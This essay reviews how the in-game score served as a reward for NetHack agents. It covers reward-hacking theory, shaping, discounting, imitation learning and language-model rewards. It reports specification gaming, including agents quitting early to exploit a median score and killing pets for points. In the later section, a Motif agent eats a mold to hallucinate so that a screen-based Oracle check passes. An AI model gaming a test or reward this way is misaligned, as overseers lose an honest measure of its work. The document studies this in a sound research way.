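Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. In the Challenge, the organisers offered prizes for a high median score. Some teams understood the game well but submitted agents that quit early or never left level 1, because the rules rewarded this.

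### Can any proxy avoid this?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely when a proxy can mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

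so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. This proxy omits the kitchen but is still safe, because it never gives a worse result a higher reward than a better one. Omitting the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable, because the robot will then prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms.

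A policy can raise its NetHack score without getting closer to winning. One that farms points on the top four levels and never wins can outscore one that wins every game with the minimum score.

Being hackable is a less serious flaw in the score than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost any practical substitute for winning would therefore be hackable, whether it counted depth, kills or completed quests. They also stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", because the agent may never find the bad policy during training.

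They worry less about complicated behaviour that does well on the true goal but badly on the proxy, because an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find it anyway. The minimum-score win, the usual example of what is wrong with NetHack's score, is behaviour of this kind. Camping matters more because it is a harmful policy that is very easy to find.

The definition is also hard to apply to the agents of 2020 and 2021. If ascension is the true reward, they all earned practically nothing, because neither the agents that camped nor those that descended won any games. A reward that is the same for every policy is unhackable with any proxy, so by this strict standard camping did no harm. Calling camping a mistake requires a finer goal than winning, such as how close an agent has come to being able to win. Researchers had no agreed measure of that, which is partly why they were using the score.

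### What the reward adds up to

In NLE's score task, the reward at each step is the change in score. Over a game of $T$ steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to the final score, $S_T$, because each earlier score $S_t$ is added once and subtracted once. The task has no larger goal that these rewards guide the agent towards. An agent that learns the task perfectly will get the highest average score it can, by whatever means the game allows.

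The baseline agents of Küttler and colleagues had a slightly different objective, because the training program squashed each reward with $\tanh(r/100)$ before using it. The squashed rewards no longer added up to the points earned. An agent that earns 1,000 points from 250 kills worth 4 points each receives a total reward of about 10 in training, but only about 1 if it earns them in a single step. The squashing therefore favoured many small gains, such as those from killing weak monsters.

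### Shaping that keeps the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a certain form of reward shaping, which gives an agent intermediate rewards, leaves its best policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explains the theorem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To help it learn, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. The bicycle can now earn more by riding in circles than by finishing, because each lap includes some steps in the right direction. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that the simulated bicycle in their experiment did this, riding around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

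The remedy is to take points away for moving backwards. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a loop that returns to its starting state earns no net shaping reward. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to every policy, so shaping also preserves the ranking of policies that are far from perfect. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

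NLE's score reward has the same form as this kind of shaping but fails one of the theorem's conditions. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi = S$, the formula gives $S_{t+1} - S_t$, which is the reward in the score task. In the undiscounted case, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero once the game is over. The final shaping reward then cancels everything the agent received earlier, so the total is zero in every game. NLE's agents keep their points when they die, so the guarantee fails because their total is $S_T$, which depends on how they played.

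The score task also lacks a true reward for the shaping to preserve. A version that satisfied the theorem would pay a reward $W$ for ascending, pay out the changes in score during play, and deduct the whole score at the end. The total would be

$$W \cdot [\text{ascended}] + S_T - S_T = W \cdot [\text{ascended}]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A character that died with 5,000 points would get the same total as one that died with 50, so farming would no longer pay.

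The correction would not have helped the agents of 2020, though. Every policy that never wins now gets a total of zero, so the agent has no lasting reason to prefer one losing policy to another. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking given by the true reward, and the true reward ranks all losing policies equally. Shaping can still speed up learning if the agent has some chance of winning.

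Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best possible play. In NetHack, that is the chance of winning from that state. The score would therefore be a useful hint if characters with more points were more likely to win. Even someone who knows the game can't easily tell whether a character with 5,000 points on level 4 is more likely to win than one with 1,150 points on level 20.

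### The effect of discounting

So far the sums have ignored the discount factor. Küttler and colleagues set it at 0.999 for the game's own rewards in their RND agents and at 0.99 for the novelty bonus. They don't state a value for the plain baseline. The table shows how much of a reward's value remains after a delay:

| Steps until the reward | Value left at 0.99 | Value left at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
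| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | Below 10⁻⁴³⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

With a discount factor of 0.999, a bonus for ascending 100,000 steps from now would have to be about 3 × 10⁴³ points to be worth one point today. For the bonus to keep half its value over those 100,000 steps, the discount factor would have to be about 0.999993.

Discounting also changes what the score reward adds up to. Collecting the terms for each $S_t$ gives

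$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(S_{t+1}-S_t) = \gamma^{T-1}S_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}S_t$$

when the starting score is zero. The weights on the right add up to 1, so the agent is maximising a weighted average of its score over the course of the game, in which early scores count most. At 0.999, the first 700 steps carry about half the weight. Such an agent would give up a much higher final score for a modest gain near the start.

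This discounting makes winning worthless to the agent, but it doesn't explain why the baseline agents died so soon. The RND Monk's games in the score task lasted 863 time steps on average, and a reward that far away still keeps 42% of its value. Discounting would be the main obstacle only for an agent that survived much longer.

It may even have discouraged camping. Suppose an agent on level 1 earns 0.25 points per step, roughly AutoAscend's average rate. At 0.999, all its future earnings are worth

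$$\frac{0.25}{1-0.999} = 250$$

points today. Taking the stairs brings 50 points at once. If the agent would earn at the same rate on level 2, the descent is worthwhile unless it adds more than a 20% risk of immediate death. An agent with no discounting and 30,000 steps ahead of it has 7,500 points to lose, and should refuse any added risk above 0.7%. The figures are only illustrative, but they fit what happened. The baseline Monks, trained on score, went down to level 5 on average. The Challenge entries that stayed on level 1 seem to have done so because their developers, who were thinking about the score of a whole game, kept them there.

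### Would a better reward have produced a win?

No agent trained on score has won in these experiments, but this is not evidence against the score, because these agents would have lost under any reward. A reward for ascension alone would have given them nothing to learn from, and the baseline had no command for picking up the Amulet.

At least three things could be holding an agent back. The reward may be misdirected, so the agent gets better at something other than winning. Its exploration may be too weak to find useful behaviour, or its credit assignment too weak to connect that behaviour with a reward that comes much later. Or the agent may lack knowledge that people bring to the game or look up, such as which corpses are poisonous.

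The results for the Monk in four of the NLE tasks help to separate misdirection from weak exploration:

| What the task rewards | Mean depth, plain baseline | Mean depth with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the Oracle | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Collecting gold | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Raising the score | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Uncovering new squares | 5.3 | 5.5 |

The Oracle task has the most accurate reward of the four, since it rewards only what the designers want. But an agent has to go down several staircases to earn that reward, and agents trained on this task hardly left level 1. Agents trained on score, which doesn't measure whether they find the Oracle, regularly reached the levels where it might be. An accurate reward that agents never received was less useful than a rough one they received often. This is a failure of exploration, and it would be far worse with a reward for ascension, which requires going down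 some 45 levels and back.

The other three tasks reward different things, yet their Monks ended up within about one level of each other, so the choice of reward probably wasn't the main limit on depth. The causes of death suggest a limit common to all three. Küttler and colleagues found that starvation and traps killed fewer characters as training went on, while stronger monsters such as gnome kings and mind flayers killed more. Chameleons, which keep changing into other creatures, also killed more. The researchers suggest that chameleons confused the agents by turning into monsters whose symbols the network had rarely seen. A person who has read about chameleons would understand the change, but the baseline had to learn about each monster by dying to it, and it didn't receive the messages that might have helped.

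Early quitting is better evidence of a misdirected objective. An agent that abandons a living character gives up any chance of winning that game, and it doesn't do so for lack of skill or knowledge. The team that explained its agent's quitting attributed it to the combination of the time limit and the median. The scout comparison also counts against the score as a measure of progress, because agents could reach the same depth with half the points. But the comparison gives less reason to think that training on something else would have brought the agents closer to winning.

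AutoAscend had far more knowledge of the game than the neural agents and no credit assignment problem, but it didn't win either. This may be partly because its programmers were trying to raise a median score, but their rules may also have been far too simple for the rest of the dungeon. BotHack's author did aim to win, and succeeded, but on an older version of the game that allowed stronger tricks, so we can't tell from either bot how much the objective mattered.

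The symbolic bots' large lead in the Challenge does not show that score is a bad target for learning, because the lead is itself measured in score. A threefold lead is much evidence of who was closer to winning only if score is a good measure of progress, and in that case there is nothing wrong with the target. Both kinds of agent also competed under the same rules, so a bad target would have affected the symbolic bots' programmers as much as the neural networks. Hambro and colleagues explain the lead by factors such as ready-made strategies and knowledge from the encyclopedia, which would apply to nearly any long task in NetHack, whatever it rewarded.

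A fair test of the score would be to train the same agent twice for the same number of steps, once on score and once on another reward, and then compare the results on a measure of progress that neither run was trained to raise. The 2020 tasks come close to this for depth, but depth alone is a poor measure of progress because a weak character can dive to level 10 and die there immediately.

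## Imitating bots and people to raise the score, 2022–2024

After the Challenge, several groups tried to make up for neural agents' weak exploration and lack of knowledge by training them to copy a better player, usually AutoAscend. The groups judged their agents mainly by in-game score. Some also reported how deep into the dungeon their agents got and how strong they became, so we can check whether higher scores came with more progress.

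### Learning by copying

Behavioural cloning trains a network on recorded games. At each recorded step, the network receives what the player saw and gives a probability to every possible key. Training then raises the probability of the key that the player pressed. In symbols, it minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)]$$

where $a_t$ is the player's action, $h_t$ is the history of the game so far, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that a network with settings $\theta$ gives to that action. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, runs over all recorded steps.

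The formula doesn't include the score, so the agent needs no reward and doesn't have to find good moves by chance. If the teacher prays when it is starving, the agent can learn to do the same.

The weakness of cloning is that mistakes build up. A typical AutoAscend game lasts about 28,000 steps, so a copy that pressed one wrong key in a thousand would make about 28 mistakes in a game of that length. Each mistake can lead to a situation that never arose in AutoAscend's games, which the copy has not been trained to handle.

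Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in the situations its own actions lead to. One way to combine it with cloning is to add the two losses together, so that the agent learns to earn reward while staying close to the teacher's recorded choices. Another, kickstarting, first trains a copy of the teacher, then trains the agent by reinforcement learning with a penalty for differing from that copy. In the NetHack experiments, the reward was the increase in score.

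### The NetHack Learning Dataset

In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro and colleagues released the NetHack Learning Dataset, which has separate collections of bot and human games. For the bot collection, they ran AutoAscend on the Challenge task and recorded the screens, keystrokes and scores of 109,545 games, totalling about 3.5 billion steps. The human collection contains 1,511,228 games that 48,454 people played on alt.org between 2009 and 2020, including about 22,000 wins.

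The server had saved the human games as terminal recordings, which contain instructions for drawing each screen but not the keys the player pressed. It kept the results in a separate list with no links to the recordings, so the team wrote an algorithm to match results to recordings and remove empty games. Compression shrank the human recordings from 38 terabytes to 229 gigabytes, which fits on a $30 drive.

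To clone the human players, a program first has to guess their keystrokes. The researchers did this in three steps.

1. Let an agent press random keys, and train a network to infer from two consecutive screens which key came between them.
2. Use this network to guess the keys in the human recordings.
3. Clone the guessed keys.

Random play covers a tiny part of NetHack, so the first network was trained on few examples of what skilled players do. The recordings also don't clearly mark where one action ends and the next begins, and a single key can produce several screens, for example while a wand's ray crosses the map. The resulting agent averaged 5 points.

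AutoAscend's recordings were much more useful. The team trained each agent for 1.5 billion steps, repeated the training ten times and tested the results on 1,024 games:

| Training | Mean score, random character | Mean score, human Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Best offline reinforcement learning method | 160 | 201 |
| Behavioural cloning | 554 | 1,058 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 868 | 2,046 |
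| Kickstarting from a clone | 962 | 2,090 |
| Reinforcement learning plus cloning | 1,282 | 2,809 |

Offline reinforcement learning trains on the rewards in recorded games without playing any itself. Cloning did not use the scores in the recordings, yet it earned more than three times as many points as offline reinforcement learning. Adding cloning to reinforcement learning raised the average with random characters by 48%, but only to 13% of AutoAscend's average of 10,105. With human recordings instead of the bot's, the combination averaged 884 points, about the same as reinforcement learning alone.

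The results for these agents give only the average score. NLE's game log also records the deepest level reached and twelve milestones, such as finishing Sokoban, killing Medusa and taking the Amulet, so the same test games could also have been used to measure progress.

### Copying AutoAscend's strategies

Piterbarg and colleagues suspected that neural agents did badly partly because they lacked AutoAscend's division into strategies. They changed the bot's code to record which of its eleven strategies had chosen each action, and collected 109,907 new games with these labels.

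Their hierarchical network first predicts which strategy the bot is following, then uses a separate part of the network for that strategy to choose the key. For example, when the character is standing on a fresh corpse with a monster nearby, the right key depends on whether the bot's eating strategy or its combat strategy is in control. An ordinary network has to work out both the strategy and the key at once.

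The researchers also tried a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which can refer back directly to earlier steps. It received the last 64 steps, along with an LSTM's summary of the whole game so far. All training runs lasted 48 hours on one graphics processor. The table gives the results for random characters:

| Network | Strategy labels | Training | Median score | Mean score | Mean dungeon level | Mean game turns |
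|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | Cloning | 403 | 658 | 1.11 | 5,351 |
| LSTM | Yes | Cloning | 614 | 931 | 1.09 | 6,983 |
| Transformer | No | Cloning | 914 | 1,318 | 1.36 | 6,088 |
| Transformer | Yes | Cloning | 731 | 1,151 | 1.26 | 7,568 |
| LSTM | No | Cloning + reinforcement learning | 779 | 1,204 | 1.07 | 8,712 |
| LSTM | Yes | Cloning + reinforcement learning | 972 | 1,551 | 1.09 | 11,435 |
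| Transformer | No | Cloning + reinforcement learning | 887 | 1,326 | 1.25 | 7,924 |
| Transformer | Yes | Cloning + reinforcement learning | 894 | 1,346 | 1.32 | 7,874 |
| AutoAscend | | Hand-written | 4,918 | 8,556 | 3.10 | 19,586 |

Piterbarg and colleagues report a 127% gain in median score, from 403 to 914, for agents that learned only from recordings. The gain came from a transformer trained without strategy labels. Adding the labels raised the LSTM's median by 52% but lowered the transformer's by 20%. Simply enlarging the LSTM's output layers did not have the same effect as adding labels. The researchers conclude that labels help a network that fits the recordings too loosely and hurt one that already fits them too closely.

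When training also included reinforcement learning, the labels raised the LSTM's median score by 25%, from 779 to 972. This was still well below the 2021 median of RAPH, which used hand-written routines.

The agents that scored higher went almost no deeper into the dungeon. The highest-scoring neural agent had 2.4 times the mean score of the plain LSTM clone and survived about twice as long, but its average dungeon level was 1.09, compared with 1.11 for the clone. An average of 1.09 means that at most 9% of its games went below level 1. Reaching new levels therefore contributed about 5 of its 1,551 points, and nearly all the rest came from surviving longer on the first level.

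Piterbarg and colleagues write that depth and survival follow a broadly similar pattern to score. This is roughly true of survival, but depth varied more with the type of network than with score. The four LSTM agents reached average depths between 1.07 and 1.11, and the four transformers between 1.25 and 1.36, although the two groups' scores overlapped. The depth figures come from the best of six training runs for each agent, and the table doesn't include experience levels or achievements.

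The team also tested whether more data or a larger network would raise the score to AutoAscend's level. As the number of recorded games grew from 10 to 100,000, the gains shrank and the mean score levelled off near 1,000. A transformer with 98.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did worse than one with 50.8 million. The team concluded that scale alone would not be enough to match AutoAscend.

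### Scaling up imitation

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack*, tested the effect of scale over a much wider range. They ran AutoAscend to record about 150 billion steps, over 40 times as many as in the original dataset. They then trained networks of 14 sizes, from 10,000 to 500 million parameters, with different amounts of computation.

For a fixed amount of computing, a larger network has to train on fewer steps. A very small network can't represent the bot's behaviour, while a very large one sees too little of it, so the best size lies in between. The researchers found this size for each budget and fitted curves through the results. With $C$ for the amount of computing, $L$ for the lowest loss and $R$ for the highest mean score, they found

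$$L \propto C^{-0.24}, \qquad R \propto C^{0.55}$$

Ten times as much computing should multiply the score by about 3.5. The network size that gave the highest score grew as $C^{0.35}$, where $C$ is the amount of computing, and the best number of recorded steps grew as $C^{0.65}$, so most of the extra computing should go into training on more recorded play.

Tuyls and colleagues forecast from these curves that a network with 43 million parameters would need 144 billion steps to reach AutoAscend's average of about 10,000 points. A second way of fitting the data gave 17 million parameters and 362 billion steps. The network they trained, following an earlier forecast, had 30 million parameters and was trained on 115 billion steps. This took a little over half the computing of the first forecast, and by the fitted relation it should still have given about 7,000 points. The network averaged 2,740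 points with random characters and 5,218 with the human Monk. Both scores were about twice the previous best for neural agents in the researchers' comparison, but well below the forecast.

In a later version of the study, the researchers used transformers and gave them the character's inventory, which earlier models trained to imitate AutoAscend had lacked. The best transformer averaged 7,784 points with the human Monk, compared with 17,274 for AutoAscend with the same character. The fitted curves levelled off well below the teacher's score in NetHack, whereas in the Atari games the researchers also tested, they levelled off at the teacher's score.

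The copies probably fell short of AutoAscend partly because it keeps records of the whole game and they could not. Their loss fell noticeably as their context grew to about 4,096 steps. Piterbarg and colleagues' transformer had direct access to only the last 64 steps and relied on an LSTM to summarise everything earlier. It was also trained on far fewer games, which may explain why its score levelled off so much lower. Both studies found that more data and larger networks were not enough for the copies to match the bot.

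Tuyls and colleagues also estimated what an agent learning from scratch would need to reach 127,000 points, the average for human games on alt.org. Their two methods gave 4.4 billion parameters with 13.2 trillion steps of play, and 67 billion parameters with 0.93 trillion steps. They did not train such an agent. A few very long games raise the human average far above the median game in the dataset, which scored 836 points, less than several of these agents averaged.

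Score was convenient for this research because it changed smoothly as computing increased, so it could be forecast. But a predictable score does not necessarily measure progress towards winning. Tuyls and colleagues published no figures for depth or experience level, and another team later found that their network, which scored 5,218 points, rarely left the first level.

### Fine-tuning without forgetting

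That team was Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024). In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, they fine-tuned the network trained on 115 billion steps, which means they continued its training with a new objective. They used reinforcement learning to raise its score, always with a human Monk.

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the agent's average score from over 5,000 points to 647, below the 776 of a network that had learned from scratch. The researchers attribute this to forgetting. At first, the agent practises almost entirely on level 1, so training adjusts the network to do better there. The same parameters also control its behaviour on deeper levels, where it was already competent, and without practice it loses that skill. When it reaches those levels, it has to learn them again.

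Wołczyk and colleagues tried three ways to prevent this. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original behaviour. Cloning during fine-tuning keeps training the agent on AutoAscend's recorded games. Kickstarting compares the agent with the original network in the situations that the agent meets, using the loss

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

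Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, $\pi_*$ is the original network and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities that $\pi_*$ and $\pi_\theta$ give for the next key differ in situation $s$. The weight $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and shrank during training, so the agent could gradually depart further from the original network.

The final agents each played 1,000 games:

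| Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level | Mean experience level | Sokoban pits filled per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 | 4.07 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 | 6.29 | 0.00 |
| With cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 | 7.30 | 0.00 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 | 7.73 | 0.04 |

The kickstarted agent scored 10,588 points, which Wołczyk and colleagues describe as the best result at the time for a neural agent playing a human Monk. This is slightly above AutoAscend's average for random characters, but only 61% of its average of 17,274 points with a human Monk.

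In this experiment, depth and experience level rose with the score. The kickstarted agent's characters were much stronger than those of the agent trained from scratch and went about a level and a half deeper, but they were still in the top few levels of a dungeon with about 50. The extra depth hardly affected their score, since reaching level 2.66 is worth only 83 points.

The discount factor can't have prevented this agent from pursuing distant rewards. It was 0.999999, so a reward 100,000 steps away kept 90% of its value. The RND agents of 2020 used 0.999.

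#### Losing the ability to solve Sokoban

Sokoban is the clearest example here of training on score working against progress. Finishing its puzzles earns the player equipment that helps for the rest of the game, but pushing a boulder into a pit doesn't immediately raise the score. The model trained to imitate AutoAscend had learned some of its ability to solve the puzzles.

To test whether fine-tuning preserved the agents' skill at Sokoban, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first entered Sokoban and had their agents continue from there. With ordinary fine-tuning, the agent lost the skill and turned to behaviour that brought points sooner. Kickstarting also had trouble preserving the skill, because early in training the agent's own games didn't reach Sokoban. Cloning worked better, since the agent kept training on the correct moves in AutoAscend's recordings.

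The agent trained with cloning still filled no pits in full games. It rarely got deep enough to find Sokoban, so the preserved skill did not help.

### What a copy of AutoAscend inherits

AutoAscend's developers were trying to raise a median score, so a network that copies their bot learns play shaped by the score, even if its own training never uses the score.

The main habit a copy inherits from the bot is staying on dungeon level 1 until experience level 8, by which time a character has at least 5,120 points. A copy that follows this rule but fights less well will usually die before it reaches experience level 8. This would explain why Piterbarg and colleagues' agents, with mean scores below 1,600 points, stayed near the top of the dungeon even as their scores improved. It also fits the kickstarted Monk, which went deeper and had an average experience level of 7.73, just below the bot's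 threshold.

Wołczyk and colleagues say their results confirm that score is "a reliable proxy for game progress", because agents with higher scores almost always did better on other measures too. But four of their five agents began as the same copy of AutoAscend. The bot first collects points and then descends, so an agent that preserves more of the bot's behaviour will do better at both. The results therefore don't show that score tracks progress among agents that learned in different ways.

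Their agent trained from scratch averaged 776 points and dungeon level 1.06. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues' Monk with RND averaged 780 points and level 5.4. The two agents would rank about equally by score, although the Monk went more than four levels deeper on average. The older agent had fewer actions to choose from and a lower discount factor, which may have made the immediate points from descending more attractive. Its greater depth doesn't necessarily mean it was closer to winning.

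Staying close to the teacher also limits how far an agent can improve. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that methods for preserving old behaviour can do harm when that behaviour is poor. AutoAscend reaches level 3.10 on average and has never won, so an agent that learns from it must at some point play differently to win.

People who win would be better to imitate, and the NetHack Learning Dataset contains about 22,000 of their games. But these recordings don't include the players' keystrokes, and in 2022 the keystrokes guessed from them were too inaccurate to improve on reinforcement learning alone.

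## Rewards drawn from language models in place of score, 2023–2025

People have written a great deal about NetHack, and language models are trained on much of that writing. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used one of these models to build a new reward. They had the model pick the more promising of two events, then trained an ordinary neural agent on its choices. The method didn't require the language model to play the game, which it did very badly when they tried.

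### From game messages to a reward

NetHack prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." Motif turns these messages into a reward in three stages.

1. Compare messages. The researchers recorded games by agents that were learning to raise their score with CDGPT5's program from the Challenge. They took 500,000 pairs of screens from these games and gave the messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. For each pair, Llama 2 chose the message that showed more progress, or neither.
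2. Fit a reward model. This is a much smaller network that gives each message a number, and training adjusts it until the numbers agree with Llama 2's choices as well as possible.
3. Train an agent by reinforcement learning on those numbers, either alone or added to a task's own reward.

In one pair, the first message was "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." The second was "It's solid stone," which appears when the character bumps into a wall. Llama 2 chose the first, on the grounds that the helm might help in fights and the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The staircase led up, so the second reason was wrong, but the choice was still sensible.

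If the reward model gives two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ the numbers $r_\phi(o_1)$ and $r_\phi(o_2)$, the estimated probability that Llama 2 prefers the first is

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Write $p$ for this probability, and let $q$ be 1 if Llama 2 chose the first message, 0 if it chose the second and ½ if it chose neither. Training minimises

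$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

averaged over all the pairs. For a pair where Llama 2 answered "neither", the loss is smallest when both messages get the same number.

Before the agent receives these numbers, the program sets the lower half to zero, because Llama 2's judgements are noisy, and divides the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A second "You kill the newt!" therefore earns an eighth of the first reward, and the total never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward, however many newts the agent kills. Under the in-game score, a hundred newts are worth a hundred times as much as one. The researchers, rather than the language model, introduced the division, which makes farming the same monster much less rewarding.

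### A higher score without training on score

Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher in-game score than agents trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues plot averages of ten training runs per method but do not list the final scores in the text. Agents trained on both rewards scored higher still, in some cases doubling the score of the agents whose games had supplied the messages. When the researchers gave the score more weight in the combined reward, the agents eventually scored no more than those trained on score alone.

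The agents got their points in different ways. Those trained on score hurried down the stairs, collecting the reward for each new level and any gold they found there, and met monsters too strong for them. Those trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, reached higher experience levels and lived longer. Those trained on both rewards built up some strength and then used it to descend, which shortened their lives.

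This is nearly the opposite of the camping seen in the Challenge and in the agent that Wołczyk and colleagues trained from scratch on score. The same reward can evidently lead to either behavior, depending on the rest of the training.

The score also gave agents a reason to kill their pets. A pet helps a weak character survive, but killing it earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that the character could have killed for points. Agents trained on score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on Motif's reward, although the second figure varied a lot between training runs.

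An agent that had perfectly learned to maximise its score would score at least as much as any other, so the comparison shows how hard it is to learn from the score, at least when starting from random play. Descending brings points at once, but the points from growing stronger come much later, which makes credit assignment harder. Llama 2 favoured messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, events that earn no points but often come before something that does, so Motif's reward arrives closer to the useful action.

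The score can be a useful reward in some settings. Wołczyk and colleagues' best agent improved greatly by training on it, but it started as a copy of AutoAscend and could already survive, so it had less to discover.

The in-game score also influenced Motif's reward. The standard instructions told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Agents trained without that sentence in the instructions still scored well, but significantly lower. The messages that Llama 2 compared also came from agents that had trained on score for a billion steps. Those agents did not have to play well. Discarding every pair with a message from a game above 700 points hardly changed the results, which collapsed only when the limit was 400 points and a few tens of thousands of pairs remained.

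### The hallucinated Oracle

The researchers also tried Motif on NLE's Oracle task, which the agents of 2020 had failed to solve. An agent trained on the task's reward alone never succeeded. With Motif's reward added, it succeeded in about 30% of games, according to Klissarov and colleagues. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 40% in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems.

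The Oracle lives on one of levels 5 to 9, but when the researchers watched the successful games, they found that the agent had learned to succeed while almost never going below level 1.

1. Survive on the first level, for thousands of steps if necessary, until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. Monsters now appear on the screen as other creatures, chosen at random.
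3. Find a monster and stand next to it without attacking.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle.

NLE then marked the task complete because, as D'Oro explains in *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, the program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was in a square next to the character. The check relied on the screen display, which hallucination changes.

In the comments on D'Oro's post, a reader called quiet_NaN doubted that the last step could work so often. With about 385 kinds of monster, the character would need to spend some 137 turns beside one for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a new character would probably die first. One of the lead researchers rechecked the agent's games and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated creature without using game time, so the agent could stand beside a monster and press Enter repeatedly without giving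 it a chance to attack.

With a 1 in 385 chance per press, an agent needs about 267 presses to have an even chance of seeing the Oracle. NLE's usual penalty for actions that take no game time would total about 0.27 over those presses, while success earned a reward of 50. The researchers also gave the task's reward a weight of 10 in the total reward, compared with 0.1 for Motif's.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the trick alone. Agents trained only on Motif's reward played sensibly, and those trained only on the Oracle reward achieved nothing. The fault existed before the rewards were combined. The test had accepted a hallucinated Oracle since 2020, but earlier agents were too weak to survive, find the mold and use it. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the Oracle reward was hackable from the start, and Motif made the agent capable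 enough to hack it. Dharna and colleagues make the same point, that a better search method may find loopholes that previous ones missed.

Changing the reward therefore can't repair a faulty test of success. Motif helped the agent learn, but finishing still meant passing the Oracle test. Even potential-based shaping, which Motif doesn't use, would only have preserved the policy that was best under the faulty test, and that policy might well have included the mold.

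The researchers fixed the test by accepting success only when the character wasn't hallucinating. Motif still solved this version, which they call oracle-sober, though less often. The fix was easy once they had seen the trick, but they couldn't have detected the trick from the success rate alone.

A slightly reworded request to Llama 2, with nearly the same meaning, led the agent to go down and look for the real Oracle, even though the faulty test was still in place. Nobody could have predicted from the wordings which one would produce the trick, so careful wording offers little protection.

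### Skills described in words

An agent trained on one reward for the whole game must still work out when to fight, descend or trade. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) divided the work into five skills, each described in ordinary language. The Discoverer explores, collects items and survives fights. The Descender and the Ascender look for stairs, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

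A newer model, Llama 3.1, compared pairs of observations separately for each of five skills, which produced five reward models. This time it saw the character's dungeon level and experience level as well as the messages, because messages alone had not given it enough context. A larger version of Llama 3.1 wrote short programs that set when each skill could start and stop. One neural network then learned all five skills, switching between them within the same game. When the researchers trained each skill in separate games, most of the skills failed to develop, because an agent that can't explore, for example, never meets a shopkeeper to practise with.

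To give the finished agent a new task, a user describes it in a sentence or two. The language model writes a program that chooses among the skills, and the agent needs no further training. The researchers compared this with agents trained specifically for each task:

| Task | MaestroMotif, no training on the task | Motif, trained on the task | Trained on the task's reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|
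| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, a town in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

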